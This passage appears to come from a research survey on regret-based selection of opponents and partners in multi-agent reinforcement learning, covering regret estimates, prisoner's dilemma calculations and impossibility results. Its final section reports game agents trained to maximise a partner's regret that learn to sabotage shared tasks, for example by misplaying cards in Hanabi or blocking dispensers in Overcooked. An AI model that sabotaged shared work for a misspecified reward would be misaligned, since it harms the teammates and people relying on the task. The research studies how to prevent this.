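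The gambling game shows what these scores could do when the choice is between opponents. Suppose the student can win a prize of 4 points or nothing, and read each payoff as an average. A payoff of 2 then means a 50% chance of winning, and a payoff of 1 means a 25% chance. Suppose also that the student's predictions are accurate, and that it has won at least once against each opponent it can currently beat. The scores, alongside AlphaStar's win-rate weight, are as follows:

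| Student and opponent | Win rate x | Exact regret | (1 − x)² | MaxMC | PVL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe student, blunderer | 50% | 2 | 0.25 | 2 | 1 |
| Safe student, sound opponent | 25% | 0 | 0.56 | 3 | 0.75 |
| Gambling student, blunderer | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gambling student, sound opponent | 0% | 1 | 1 | 4 or 0 | 0 |

In the last row, MaxMC is 4 if the student has ever beaten the sound opponent, perhaps in an earlier phase when it sometimes played safe. Otherwise it is 0.

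For the safe student, MaxMC reverses the order given by exact regret. Its estimate assumes that if the student wins once by luck, a better policy could win every time, so the sound opponent appears to offer the most room for improvement when it actually offers none. With two opponents, MAESTRO gives 95% of the games to the one with the higher score, so this reversal changes what the student learns. Exact regret would send the safe student mostly to the blunderer, where gambling is rewarded, while MaxMC would send it mostly to the sound opponent, where it would keep playing safe.

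In this win-or-lose game, MaxMC equals 4(1 − x) once the student has won at least once. It is therefore a win-rate rule that also excludes opponents the student has never beaten. LaserTag also has draws, but a single win still sets R_max to its maximum of 1, and the score then rises as the student's expected result gets worse. This makes it harder to credit MAESTRO's advantage over its win-rate variant to regret itself, because leaving out unbeaten opponents may also have helped.

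PVL in the same game equals 4x(1 − x), so it is highest for opponents that the student beats about half the time. For the safe student, it correctly ranks the blunderer slightly above the sound opponent. For the gambling student, PVL against the sound opponent is zero, because the student always loses and has learned to expect it, so PVL gives no reason to pair them.

Choosing opponents by win rate takes account of how badly the student is doing but not how well it could do. For the safe student, the (1 − x)² rule allots 69% of games to the sound opponent and 31% to the blunderer. Gambling is better than playing safe only if the blunderer's share is above a third, so the student keeps its Nash equilibrium policy. With (1 − x) instead of (1 − x)², the blunderer's share would be 40% and the student would start to gamble. A win-rate rule can therefore also encourage exploitation by including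 weak opponents, even though it doesn't prioritize them.

#### Evidence on the estimates

These calculations assume accurate predictions, which students often lack. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, tested the two scores in JaxNav, a simulation in which a robot crosses a cluttered map using laser range readings. They compared each map's two scores with a trained agent's success rate on that map, using 2,500 maps spread evenly from those the agent always failed to those it always solved.

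MaxMC did not correlate with learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the success rate, and correlated only slightly with p. PVL correlated weakly with learnability, but its scores varied so much that they were often high on maps the agent had already mastered. With accurate predictions, MaxMC should have been lower on easy maps than on hard ones that the agent had solved at least once. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the agent predicts its payoffs badly because it sees little of its surroundings. Exact regret worked well for choosing levels in settings simple enough for them to compute it, so the problem seems to lie in the estimates of regret.

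Their alternative tests the current agent on thousands of random levels, keeps those with the highest learnability, and trains the agent on a mixture of these and new random levels. It outperformed methods based on estimated regret in four sets of tasks, including a multi-robot version of JaxNav, where the earlier methods had failed to beat training on random levels. They also tested robustness more directly than MAESTRO's tournaments did, by sampling 10,000 solvable levels and measuring each agent's success on those where it did worst. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* adopted learnability as its score because of these findings.

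Learnability has a weakness of its own when used to choose opponents. An agent that solves a deterministic maze on half its attempts could learn to solve it every time, but in a game, a 50% win rate may be the best that any policy can achieve. For example, an opponent that plays rock-paper-scissors at random, with replays after draws, has the highest possible learnability but causes no regret. Rutherford and colleagues studied how to choose levels, not opponents, so their results don't show how often this would matter.

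Mead and colleagues found that the learnability method can struggle even in mazes. They added a key and a locked door to a standard maze task, so that in a small share of random mazes the agent had to fetch the key first. Prioritized Level Replay did very badly on this task with either MaxMC or PVL, but much better with their own estimate, Maximised Negative Advantage. To compute it, they add the reward collected so far to the payoff the student then expects, and find the moment in the episode when this total is highest. They treat that total as something a better policy could have achieved, and the estimate is how far the actual result fell below it.

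That reasoning assumes an environment without chance events, but an opponent can introduce them. If the opponent stumbles at random and then recovers, the student's prospects rise and fall for reasons unrelated to its own actions, and the estimate counts this as regret. In a one-move game with accurate predictions, the estimate is proportional to PVL because positive and negative surprises balance out. Setting the score to zero for anything the student has never solved would also hide the sound opponent from a student that always gambles.

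Cho, Im and colleagues (2025) propose a different correction in *TRACED*. They break the regret of a single action into three parts: an error in the student's valuation of its position, a difference in immediate reward, and a difference in future payoff. They argue that PVL captures only the first. To capture some of the third, they train a model to predict what the student will observe next, and add the model's average error to PVL. Their full method also favours levels where practice seems to reduce estimated regret on other levels. In mazes, it matched or exceeded the competing methods after half as many updates.

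An opponent is part of what makes the student's next observation hard to predict, so the added term would be high for any erratic opponent, whether or not the student could exploit it. The random rock-paper-scissors player is again the extreme case, because nobody can predict its moves and its exploitability is zero. An opponent that always plays rock is perfectly predictable, and the student could beat it every time.

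### Using regret to test a football agent

Another way to estimate regret is to let other policies take the student's place and see whether they do better. Samvelyan used a search program that works this way, MADRID (Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity), to test the football agent TiZero. TiZero had trained for 45 days on a large computing cluster, and no best response to it was available, so MADRID used 51 reference policies: 48 versions of TiZero saved during training and three simple programs that come with the game.

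For a starting position θ, the estimated regret is

V(reference, TiZero; θ) − V(TiZero, TiZero; θ).

The payoff is 1 if the first team scores, −1 if it concedes, and 0 if neither happens within a short spell of play. TiZero is both the student and the opponent in this formula, so high regret can come from a fault in either role, matching the two parts of the zero-sum identity. Slow dribblers exploited TiZero as an opponent because it failed to stop them, and it fell short as the student when it scored own goals.

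For each reference policy and region of the pitch, the search stores the position with the highest regret so far. It then makes small random changes to stored positions to find ones with higher regret, averaging each regret estimate over four repetitions. Random positions gave an average regret just below zero, because TiZero is usually the better policy. After the search, a nominally weaker reference policy outperformed TiZero in about 90% of the stored positions, and the reference policies scored against TiZero about 70% of the time.

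Some of the differences may be luck, since football results are noisy and the search keeps the highest of many estimates. The specific mistakes that Samvelyan found on video are harder to attribute to luck. The average result of any reference policy can't exceed that of a best response, so this method tends to understate regret, whereas MaxMC can overstate it. The method can only find weaknesses that at least one reference policy exploits. If a trick like the one that beats KataGo also worked against TiZero, but no reference policy used it, the weakness would not show up in TiZero's score.

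## Which partners regret selects in a prisoner's dilemma, and what they teach

In a zero-sum game, the student can gain only at its opponent's expense. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, it can gain either by cooperating with a partner that would retaliate against betrayal or by betraying a partner that wouldn't. Regret counts both kinds of missed gain equally, so a regret-maximising teacher may choose partners that teach cooperation or exploitation, depending on what the student already does.

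In a single round with the payoffs used earlier (4 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 for a lone defector and 0 for its partner), a student has a regret of 1 if it cooperates and 0 if it defects, whatever its partner does. Minimax regret therefore selects defection, as does Nash equilibrium.

In other games, minimax regret and Nash equilibrium can lead to different choices. *Iterated Regret Minimization* (Halpern and Pass, 2008) applies minimax regret to the traveller's dilemma, in which two players each ask an airline for between $2 and $100. If they ask for the same amount, both receive it. Otherwise both receive the lower amount, plus $2 for whoever asked for less and minus $2 for the other. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to ask for $2. But a player who asks for $2 when the other asks for $100 gets $4 instead of a possible $101, a regret of $97. Asking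 for anything from $96 to $100 never causes a regret above $3. When 51 game theorists submitted strategies for this game, $97 did best, with an average payoff of $85.09, while those who asked for $2 averaged $3.92. Minimax regret thus has no general bias towards selfish play, because its choice depends on how much a player could lose by each mistake.

### Counting the partner's reactions

The definition of regret matters more in a repeated game. The regret used here holds the partner's policy fixed, so it accounts for how the partner would have responded if the student had behaved differently. External regret, a more common measure, holds the partner's actual moves fixed.

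Tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, shows the difference. Two tit-for-tat players cooperate for three rounds and earn 12 points each. If the partner's three cooperative moves were fixed, constant defection would earn 15, so external regret is 3. But a tit-for-tat partner would retaliate, so the most any policy can earn against it is 13, and regret that accounts for its reactions is 1.

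Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, point out that if both players minimise external regret in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, their average play converges to mutual defection. Tit-for-tat does badly by this measure because its external regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Under their alternative measure, which accounts for the opponent's reactions, two tit-for-tat players have an average regret that shrinks towards zero. They also find that minimising this measure can lead to more cooperative play in the stag hunt, a game in which cooperation pays only if both players choose it. A teacher that computed regret against frozen copies would be using this second kind of measure, because each copy is a policy that can react, so it would not automatically push the student towards constant defection.

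### Three rounds against three partners

Suppose that the teacher can choose between an unconditional cooperator, a constant defector and a tit-for-tat player, and that each game lasts three rounds. The best response to the cooperator is to defect every time, for 5 + 5 + 5 = 15 points. Against the defector, it is also to defect every time, for 3. Against tit-for-tat, the student should cooperate twice and defect in the last round, when there is no time left for retaliation, for 4 + 4 + 5 = 13. The table gives the payoffs of three simple students, with their regrets in brackets:

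| Student | Against cooperator | Against defector | Against tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response | 15 | 3 | 13 |
| Always cooperates | 12 (3) | 0 (3) | 12 (1) |
| Always defects | 15 (0) | 3 (0) | 7 (6) |
| Plays tit-for-tat | 12 (3) | 2 (1) | 12 (1) |

The tit-for-tat student has the most regret against the cooperator, the only partner it could betray without consequences. A regret-maximising teacher would pair them, and the student would learn to defect. The student that always defects has regret only against tit-for-tat, against which it would learn to cooperate for two rounds. For the student that always cooperates, the cooperator and the defector tie for the most regret, and defection is the best response to both.

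Training could therefore cycle. A defecting student meets tit-for-tat and learns to cooperate until the last round. Suppose it also learns to answer defection with defection. Its regrets are then 2 against the cooperator, 1 against the defector and 0 against tit-for-tat, so the teacher switches to the cooperator. If the student returns to constant defection, the cycle starts again.

All three students earn least against the defector, so a payoff-minimising teacher would always choose the defector, always teach defection and never start this cycle. Selecting by regret at least gives a defecting student the partner from which it could learn to cooperate.

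These regrets are exact, but estimates could miss them. If both players are deterministic and the student predicts its payoffs accurately, no game turns out better than predicted. Positive value loss, the estimate that MAESTRO used for car racing, would then be zero for all nine pairings. A tit-for-tat student would appear to have nothing to gain from the cooperator until the student happened to defect while exploring.

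### When the student does not know its partner

So far, each best response has been fitted to a known partner. In practice, the student may have to work out who it is playing. A constant defector gives itself away in the first round, but the cooperator and tit-for-tat make identical moves until the student defects. Here are the regrets of three plans, all of which defect for the rest of the game if the partner opens with defection:

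| Plan | Against cooperator | Against defector | Against tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate twice, then defect | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperate once, then defect twice | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Choose between the first two plans at random | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

The last row gives the lowest worst-case regret any student can achieve, though other mixtures do equally well. No student can do better because the teacher can supply the cooperator three quarters of the time and tit-for-tat one quarter. Each of the three plans then has an average regret of exactly 1.5, and no other plan has less.

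In this short game, defecting in round two is a gamble on the partner's type, because the student doesn't see whether the partner retaliates until round three, after it has chosen its own last move. In a longer game, the student can use what it learns. For example, it can defect in the first round, cooperate in the second, and watch the partner's second move. If the partner still cooperates, the student defects from then on. If the partner retaliates, the student cooperates until the last round. If the partner defects in the first round, the student defects throughout.

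The student gives up few points by running this test. It gains one point in the first round against tit-for-tat and loses four in the second, so its regret is 3 however long the game lasts. Its regret against the cooperator is 1, for the one round in which it cooperated. In a ten-round game, a student that never tests and cooperates until the last round has a regret of 9 against the cooperator, and one that always defects has a regret of 27 against tit-for-tat. The lowest worst-case regret is about 2.5, which the student reaches by testing with probability 9/11 and otherwise cooperating until the last round. Minimax regret thus favours students that check whether a partner will retaliate and exploit it if it doesn't.

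The unconditional cooperator suffers most of the partners' losses. Each time the student cooperates with it, the student gives up one point and the partner receives four, so the partner's total payoff is four times the student's regret against it. Over ten rounds, it earns 36 points against the student that never tests, but about 10 against the minimax-regret student. The tit-for-tat partner loses much less, earning 33 points when the student tests it and 36 when the student doesn't.

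#### Partners that do not forgive

Testing is cheap only because tit-for-tat forgives. A grim-trigger partner cooperates until the student defects once, and then defects for the rest of the game. If the student defects in the first of ten rounds against such a partner, its regret is at least 27. Adding a grim-trigger partner to the other three therefore changes the minimax-regret policy considerably:

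| Rounds | Lowest worst-case regret without grim trigger | Cooperator's payoff | Lowest worst-case regret with grim trigger | Cooperator's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 6 | 1.5 | 6 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 10 | 6.75 | 27 |
| 100 | 2.9 | 12 | 74.25 | 297 |

Full cooperation would earn the cooperator 12, 40 and 400 points in games of these lengths. In longer games, an unforgiving partner in the pool protects the gullible one, because the student can't tell them apart without defecting, and defecting against the unforgiving partner would lose it too many points. Whether minimax regret leads to exploitation therefore depends on the other partners in the pool as well as the gullible one.

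#### Agents that learn to identify their partners

Trained agents can learn to respond to a partner's type in this way. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents with memory on 100-round prisoner's dilemmas. The scripted partners had random probabilities of cooperating in the first round and after each possible outcome of the previous round. The agents were not told which partner they faced. An agent trained only on these partners learned to identify each one and switch to a best response within a single game.

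That ability made the agent exploitable. When Weis and colleagues froze the agent and trained a second one against it, the second learned extortion, making cooperation worthwhile for its partner while keeping most of the benefit. Two extorters trained against each other then moved towards cooperation. In the full experiment, agents played half their games against each other and half against scripted partners, and learned to cooperate. They defected instead if they trained only with each other or were told who their partner was.

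Weis and colleagues drew the scripted partners at random, so their experiment doesn't test selection by regret. But it suggests which partners regret might select if the frozen copies could adapt during a game. The best response to such a copy may be to extort it. If so, a student that shared the gains equally would have high regret, and the teacher would treat equal sharing as a weakness to correct. If both agents kept learning, the pressure to extort might instead lead to cooperation, but a frozen copy can't learn to resist extortion.

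### An experiment with nine scripted partners

Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, come closest to testing these calculations. Ad hoc teamwork means cooperating with unfamiliar partners without prior agreement. They used the same payoffs and three rounds, with nine scripted partners:

- an unconditional cooperator, a constant defector and a partner that moves at random;
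- two tit-for-tat players, one of which opens with cooperation and the other with defection;
- two reversed versions, which do the opposite of the student's last move;
- one partner that cooperates until the student defects, and one that defects until the student cooperates.

The student could also meet a copy of itself. Its score was then the average payoff of the two copies, so it shared an interest with its partner, unlike with the scripted partners.

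Villin and colleagues trained the student while also adjusting how likely it was to meet each partner. One version shifted probability towards partners against which the student had high regret (minimax regret), and another towards those against which it had a low payoff (maximin). They compared these with training on all partners equally, with self-play, and with fictitious play, which draws on the student's past versions. The game is small enough to compute payoffs and regrets exactly. They tested the students with 512 new partners, generated by randomly altering the scripted ones.

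| Training method | Average payoff, training partners | Lowest payoff | Highest regret | Average payoff, new partners | Lowest payoff | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax regret | 8.23 | 2.26 | 3.79 | 7.96 | 2.78 | 4.35 |
| Maximin payoff | 7.69 | 3.00 | 9.00 | 8.34 | 3.00 | 9.00 |
| All partners equally | 8.54 | 2.00 | 4.97 | 8.07 | 2.48 | 5.63 |
| Self-play | 7.25 | 0.47 | 10.19 | 6.49 | 0.86 | 9.65 |
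| Fictitious play | 7.06 | 0.14 | 10.56 | 6.33 | 0.56 | 9.96 |
| Untrained random play | 7.40 | 1.50 | 5.50 | 7.47 | 2.18 | 5.20 |

With the training partners, each of the first three methods did best on the measure it was designed to improve. With new partners, minimax regret still had the lowest worst-case regret, but maximin had the highest average payoff. Self-play and fictitious play did worse on average than random play in both settings.

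The maximin student defects in the first round and keeps defecting for as long as its partner does. This guarantees it 3 points, the most anyone can earn from a constant defector. Once a partner has cooperated, the student cooperates or defects with equal probability. Villin and colleagues explain that training concentrated on a defecting partner, so the student rarely met cooperation and never learned to respond to it. Its regret is highest when it plays a copy of itself. The two defect throughout and earn 3 points each, when they could have earned 12.

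The minimax-regret student cooperates in the first round about 70% of the time. If its partner also opens with cooperation, the student cooperates about 80% of the time in the second round and 50% to 70% of the time in the third, depending on the earlier moves. If its partner opens with defection, the student defects in both remaining rounds, even if the partner cooperates in the second. The student is therefore a fairly cooperative reciprocator that sometimes defects without provocation, as expected from the calculation with three partners.

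The student cooperates in the last round for a different reason, probably the chance of meeting a copy of itself, since the two copies' average payoff rises when either cooperates. Against a scripted partner, defecting in that round always earns the student one point more, because nobody can retaliate afterwards. A student scored only on its own payoff might well cooperate less. The experiment is good evidence that minimax regret can produce a more cooperative policy than maximin, but weaker evidence that individual regret alone would do so.

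Some of the published regrets are also hard to reconcile with the list of partners. Villin and colleagues say the policy trained equally on all partners roughly cooperates until the partner defects. Against the reversed tit-for-tat player that opens with cooperation, such a policy would earn 4 + 0 + 1 = 5 points, while constant defection would earn 15. Its regret would be 10, twice the highest regret the table lists for this method. The policies are probably better evidence than the exact regret scores.

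#### Results in a shared kitchen

Villin and colleagues repeated the comparison in a version of Overcooked, the shared-reward cooking game. They trained ten partner policies for training and another ten for testing, with rewards that ranged from slightly spiteful to strongly team-minded. They also tested the students with partners from Melting Pot, an existing collection of multi-agent tests. The results below combine two kitchens and average over three training runs:

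| Training method | Average payoff, new partners | Lowest payoff | Highest regret | Average payoff, Melting Pot | Lowest payoff | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin payoff | 195.7 | 66.0 | 266.4 | 273.8 | 224.9 | 118.0 |
| Minimax regret | 172.2 | 65.1 | 248.2 | 206.8 | 148.7 | 187.1 |
| All partners equally | 151.4 | 33.6 | 327.1 | 171.8 | 106.3 | 228.1 |

Maximin did best overall. With the Melting Pot partners, it even had lower worst-case regret than minimax regret, the method designed to minimise it. Minimax regret came second on average payoff and had the lowest worst-case regret with the other new partners, although that difference is small compared with the variation between runs.

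Villin and colleagues suggest that their estimates of the best responses were too rough. They could no longer compute best responses exactly, so they trained a separate policy for each training partner and used its payoff as the benchmark. If some of those policies were poor, the teacher would have underestimated regret against the corresponding partners. The earlier Overcooked result of You and colleagues, which also favoured low payoff over estimated regret, may have a similar cause.

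The partners also help explain why maximin worked in the kitchen and failed in the prisoner's dilemma. Villin and colleagues argue that low payoff is a reasonable guide as long as the student's choices affect its payoff with every partner. The prisoner's dilemma also meets this condition, since the student can earn anything from 0 to 3 points against a constant defector. The condition guarantees that the student has something to learn from each partner at the start, but a payoff-minimising teacher can keep choosing a partner after the student has learned what that partner can teach. In the kitchen, the partner with the lowest payoff was probably a poor or awkward cook, and practice with it could still teach useful skills.

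### Regret that training cannot remove

A regret-maximising teacher can also get stuck. In the three-round game, no policy has a worst-case regret below 1.5, because the student can't tell the cooperator from tit-for-tat in time. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) calls this irreducible regret and shows that it can stop a student from improving where it still could.

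Their main example is a pair of T-shaped mazes that look identical to the student. The goal is on the left in one and on the right in the other, and the student earns 1 point for finding it and −1 for going the wrong way. The best it can do is guess, which leaves a regret of 1 in each maze. Ordinary mazes are worth at most 0.9 points, so regret in them cannot exceed 0.9. The teacher therefore keeps choosing the T-mazes, from which the student has nothing more to learn. The student may never learn to solve the ordinary mazes, even though its policy would still be a minimax-regret policy.

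The same thing could happen with partners. In the ten-round game with a cooperator, a defector, a tit-for-tat player and a grim-trigger player, the lowest worst-case regret is 6.75. The teacher can hold the student at that level by supplying the cooperator three quarters of the time and the grim-trigger player one quarter. It gains nothing by supplying the defector unless the student's regret against it is higher than 6.75. A student loses one point each time it cooperates with the defector, so it could do this in six of the ten rounds without the teacher supplying the defector. A student that had practised against the defector would lose at most one point, because the defector can be identified in the first round.

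Beukman and colleagues tested the problem in tasks designed to have a lot of irreducible regret, using exact regret to rule out bad estimates as the cause. Prioritized Level Replay trained the student almost entirely on T-mazes, and the student did poorly on ordinary mazes. In another task, the student had to choose the right lever out of 64. Sometimes it could see the answer, and sometimes it had to guess for rewards ten times as large. The teacher concentrated on the guessing version, and the student then failed even when it could see the answer. The results were less clear when the teacher could blindfold the student in a maze. The teacher did so almost every time, but the student still learned to solve many ordinary mazes.

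A proposed remedy, ReMiDi, trains the student in stages. The first stage finds a minimax-regret policy in the usual way. The next stage keeps the student's behaviour unchanged in every situation that could arise in the levels already chosen, and minimises the largest regret in the remaining levels. Further stages repeat the process. This never raises the worst-case regret, and it solved the visible-lever task perfectly. A simulated four-legged robot scored 257 with ReMiDi and −50 with Prioritized Level Replay. In the game with four partners, a second stage could teach the student to defect against the defector without changing how it treats partners that open with cooperation.

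Beukman and colleagues acknowledge that irreducible regret has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. Often one policy can do well on every level, and imperfect regret estimates make the teacher less likely to get stuck. Partners may cause the problem more often than mazes do, because two partners can behave identically until the student gives up reward to tell them apart. No experiment seems to have measured how often this happens when a teacher chooses partners by regret.

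### Partners that no learner can handle

The smallest achievable regret depends on which partners are possible. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022) prove in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* that, in infinitely repeated games, no student can learn to cooperate with every partner if partners can use any strategy. Their measure of regret compares the learner's long-run average payoff with that of the best policy from a fixed list, taking the partner's reactions into account.

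The first example uses grim-trigger partners. Suppose the learner has two actions and faces one of two possible partners. One coordinates with the learner for 2 points a round as long as the learner always plays the first action, and the other does the same for the second. If the learner makes the wrong move, either partner switches permanently to an option worth only 1 point. The learner therefore can't recover from a wrong first move, and choosing that move at random gives it an expected 1.5 points a round when it could have had 2.

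One might hope to avoid this by considering only forgiving partners. Loftin and Oliehoek require that if the learner eventually settles on an action, its long-run average payoff doesn't depend on what it did before. Even then, they prove that for any learning algorithm there is a forgiving partner that causes regret. Their proof uses a game in which both players choose one of N actions and earn 1 point if they match. It deals with two kinds of learner:

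- If the learner eventually settles on one action, the partner plays at random until this has almost certainly happened. From then on, it matches only the action that the learner was least likely to settle on. The learner probably never tries that action again, so it earns about 1/N a round when it could have earned 1.
- If the learner never stops switching, the partner plays at random after each switch until the learner has probably switched again. Only then would it start to match. Any action would earn 1 in the long run, but the learner never stays with one long enough to find out.

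A learner might also decide at random which kind to be. To cover this case, Loftin and Oliehoek combine the two arguments and show that, for N of at least 3, some partner always causes a regret of at least

½ [ (N − 2)/N − δ ]²,

where δ can be any positive number below (N − 2)/N, however small. With ten actions, this is close to 0.32 points a round, and with very many actions it approaches 0.5.

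Earlier algorithms avoid the problem by assuming that the partner shows the long-run consequences of an action within a limited time. This assumption excludes some ordinary learners. For example, a partner that responds to the student's whole past record may need another thousand rounds to change its behaviour after a thousand rounds of the same action. However, the partners in the proof are very unusual, since each is built to defeat one particular algorithm. It may even be impossible to program such a partner against a learner that chooses at random whether to settle. It is not known whether any computable algorithm can succeed with every computable forgiving partner.

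Loftin and Oliehoek suggest assuming that partners adapt rationally, given what they believe about the learner. *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate* (Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok, 2024) makes the related assumption that each member of a population keeps its external regret low and that any two members cooperate well with each other. These assumptions don't guarantee that a newcomer can cooperate with the members immediately, because the population may rely on arbitrary conventions, such as a particular sequence of opening moves. But the newcomer can learn from records of members playing each other. It imitates them until a good pattern of play is established, then commits to its side of that pattern. This takes far fewer examples than learning to imitate a member for the whole game.

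The problem is more limited for a teacher that selects from a fixed set of frozen copies. With the forgiving set of partners in the earlier table, the lowest worst-case regret falls to about 0.03 points a round over 100 rounds, but adding a grim-trigger partner raises it to 0.74. The impossibility proof is more relevant when the method trains new partners to maximise the student's regret, because that objective rewards the kind of obstruction the proof uses. Such a partner may also harm a shared task. *ROTATE* (2025) includes a small game in which the teammate that maximises regret also minimises the team's payoff.

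## Why partners trained to maximise regret sabotage shared tasks

MAESTRO's teacher picks partners from saved copies of the student, and each copy learned to raise its own payoff. A teacher could instead train new partners and reward them for the student's regret. This might produce partners unlike any earlier version of the student, but it also rewards them for making the student fail. When a team shares one payoff, the whole team fails when the student does. Several groups of researchers have found that agents trained this way sabotage tasks they could have completed.

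### From designing mazes to designing partners

PAIRED can design partners instead of mazes if its adversary becomes a player. This partner plays some games with the student and others with the antagonist, and its reward is still the gap between their scores:

V(antagonist, partner) − V(student, partner),

where V is the team's payoff. The antagonist affects only the first term, so it can raise the difference only by playing as well as possible with this partner. It therefore moves towards a best response. If it gets there, the partner's reward equals the student's cooperative regret, meaning regret measured in a payoff that the whole team shares.

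A partner that nobody can work with gets no reward under this rule, just as the maze designer got none for an unreachable goal. To be rewarded, the partner has to do well with the antagonist and badly with the student. It can do this by following a convention that the student doesn't know but would benefit from learning, such as always passing onions over the left-hand counter. But it can also cooperate with the antagonist and obstruct the student. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, warn that PAIRED allows this.

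### When a bad move creates more regret

Even in a single round, the partner may choose a move that is bad for everyone. *ROTATE* gives this example, in which each cell is the team's payoff:

| | Partner plays X | Partner plays Y |
|---|---|---|
| **Student plays A** | 5 | 1 |
| **Student plays B** | 5 | 0 |

Suppose the student plays A with probability p. If the partner plays X, the team earns 5 whatever the student does, so regret is 0. If the partner plays Y, a best response earns 1 and the student earns p on average, so regret is 1 − p. The partner therefore gets more reward from Y unless the student always plays A. Playing Y instead of X lowers the team's average payoff by at least 4 points, while raising regret by at most 1. Y is also the move that minimises the team's payoff, whatever the value of p.

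The student does learn to play A from this partner, but playing A is useful only with partners that play Y, and a partner trying to help the team would never play Y.

An obvious remedy is to require competence, the ability to reach a set return with at least one suitable teammate. Any threshold above 1 rules out Y. However, a partner can sometimes do a lot of damage while giving up very little competence, as in this game from Lauffer and colleagues:

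| | Partner plays C | Partner plays D | Partner plays E |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Student plays A** | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| **Student plays B** | 0 | −1 | 1 |

If the student always plays B, its regret is 1 against C, 1.9 against D and 0 against E. A regret-maximising partner therefore plays D, even though C would earn the team more whatever the student played. D can still earn 0.9 with the right teammate, so the partner looks almost fully competent.

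### Handshakes

In a longer game, the partner may not have to give up any competence. It can cooperate fully with its best response, but if its teammate makes a move that the best response would not have made, it can sabotage the game from then on. Two players who coordinate well never reach most of the situations a game allows, so the partner can behave arbitrarily badly in those situations without lowering its score with the best response.

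*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) uses the term "handshake" for an action that lets a player identify its teammate. In its example from Overcooked, a cook puts a plate in a strange place. A teammate that trained with this cook picks the plate up, while any other teammate keeps fetching onions. If the plate stays where it is, the cook sabotages the rest of the game. The two kinds of teammate might otherwise cook in much the same way, so the low score is little evidence of how their strategies actually differ.

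A handshake usually lowers the score very little, but sometimes it lowers it more. Sarkar and colleagues tested a game in which two players stand on a line of five spots and earn points by moving to the same one. Stepping off the line ends the game with a large penalty. They trained an agent to score well with its own copy and badly with an earlier agent. In 16% of its games with the earlier agent, a player stepped off the line. With its own copy, the agent averaged 1.62 points out of 2, which suggests that it used some moves to identify its partner.

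#### Sabotage in Hanabi

Some of the clearest early evidence comes from the card game Hanabi. Players see each other's cards but not their own, and give hints so that the team can stack cards in the right order. A perfect score is 25. The team loses one of its three lives for each misplayed card, and losing all three ends the game with a score of 0.

Cui, Lupu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi*, trained agents to score well with copies of themselves and badly with one fixed partner. The agents played about a quarter of their games with the fixed partner, with their rewards reversed. This is close to training on regret, with the fixed partner in the student's place and the agent's copy as the best response.

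The agents averaged about 23.9 points with their own copies and almost none with the fixed partner. They kept the score low by playing cards that earlier hints had shown to be unplayable. They did this between 1.1 and 2.4 times a game, depending on the partner, compared with at most 0.1 times for agents trained by a method designed to prevent it. The saboteurs caused an average of 2.67 of the three lives lost per game.

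They also played about 1.6 such cards a game with partners they had not trained against. They had therefore learned to recognise their own copies and end the game early with any other partner, rather than finding a weakness in one particular partner.

Lauffer and colleagues saw something similar in an Overcooked kitchen. Agents trained to be incompatible scored 240 with their usual teammates and about 1 with others, because they blocked the plate dispenser. When the training method ruled out sabotage, agents scored 240 with both, so the kitchen itself didn't make the teams incompatible.

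### The sabotage game

*ROTATE* measures this behaviour in a game small enough to check every situation. Two players each choose H, T or S in up to five rounds, and both receive the payoff shown:

| | H | T | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| **H** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **T** | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| **S** | −1 | −1 | −1 |

If either player chooses S, for "sabotage", the game ends at once. Both players see the full history of moves. Four pairs of moves let the game continue, so there are 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 = 341 histories after which a player still has a choice.

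Regret rewards S because a partner can use it to lower the student's score without lowering the score of its best response. If a student picks H or T at random in each round, a partner that always plays H earns 2.5 on average with the student and 5 with its best response, so regret is 2.5. If the partner instead plays H until its teammate plays T, and then plays S, it still earns 5 with its best response but only about 0.03 with the student. Regret rises to 4.97, while the partner's competence, measured from the start of the game, remains perfect.

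The trained partners behaved much like this. In three training runs, the last partner trained on ordinary regret was almost certain to play S in more than a third of the 341 situations. With *ROTATE*'s own objective, which also rewards partners for staying competent in the situations they meet during training, the probability of S was close to zero in all 341. Rewarding competence only from the start of the game was less effective, leaving the average probability of S at 0.21 even with the largest reward tested. These figures count every situation equally, including those that rarely come up, so they don't show how often a game would end in sabotage.

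The evidence from larger tasks is less clear. *ROTATE* compares objectives in five Overcooked kitchens and a two-agent apple-gathering game. Students whose partners had trained on ordinary regret did worse with new partners in every task except one kitchen, where the cooks can work separately. Adding a reward for competence from the start of the game narrowed the gap in four of the six tasks. Sabotage that escapes a check at the start of the game may therefore be less common in these tasks than in a game with a button for sabotage.

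The same paper tests for handshakes directly by replacing some of the best response's moves with random ones. A partner that punished any unexpected move would score much worse if even a few moves changed. The returns of *ROTATE*'s partners barely changed in the apple game when half the moves were random, and fell from 141 to 136 in one kitchen when a fifth of the moves were random. These are averages over many partners, so the test could miss a rare partner that sabotages the task.

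### Sabotage caused by a weak antagonist

Partners trained with PAIRED sometimes commit sabotage that exact regret would not reward. Lauffer and colleagues tried PAIRED on a mixed-motive game in which the student chooses the row and the partner the column, with the student's payoff first:

| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
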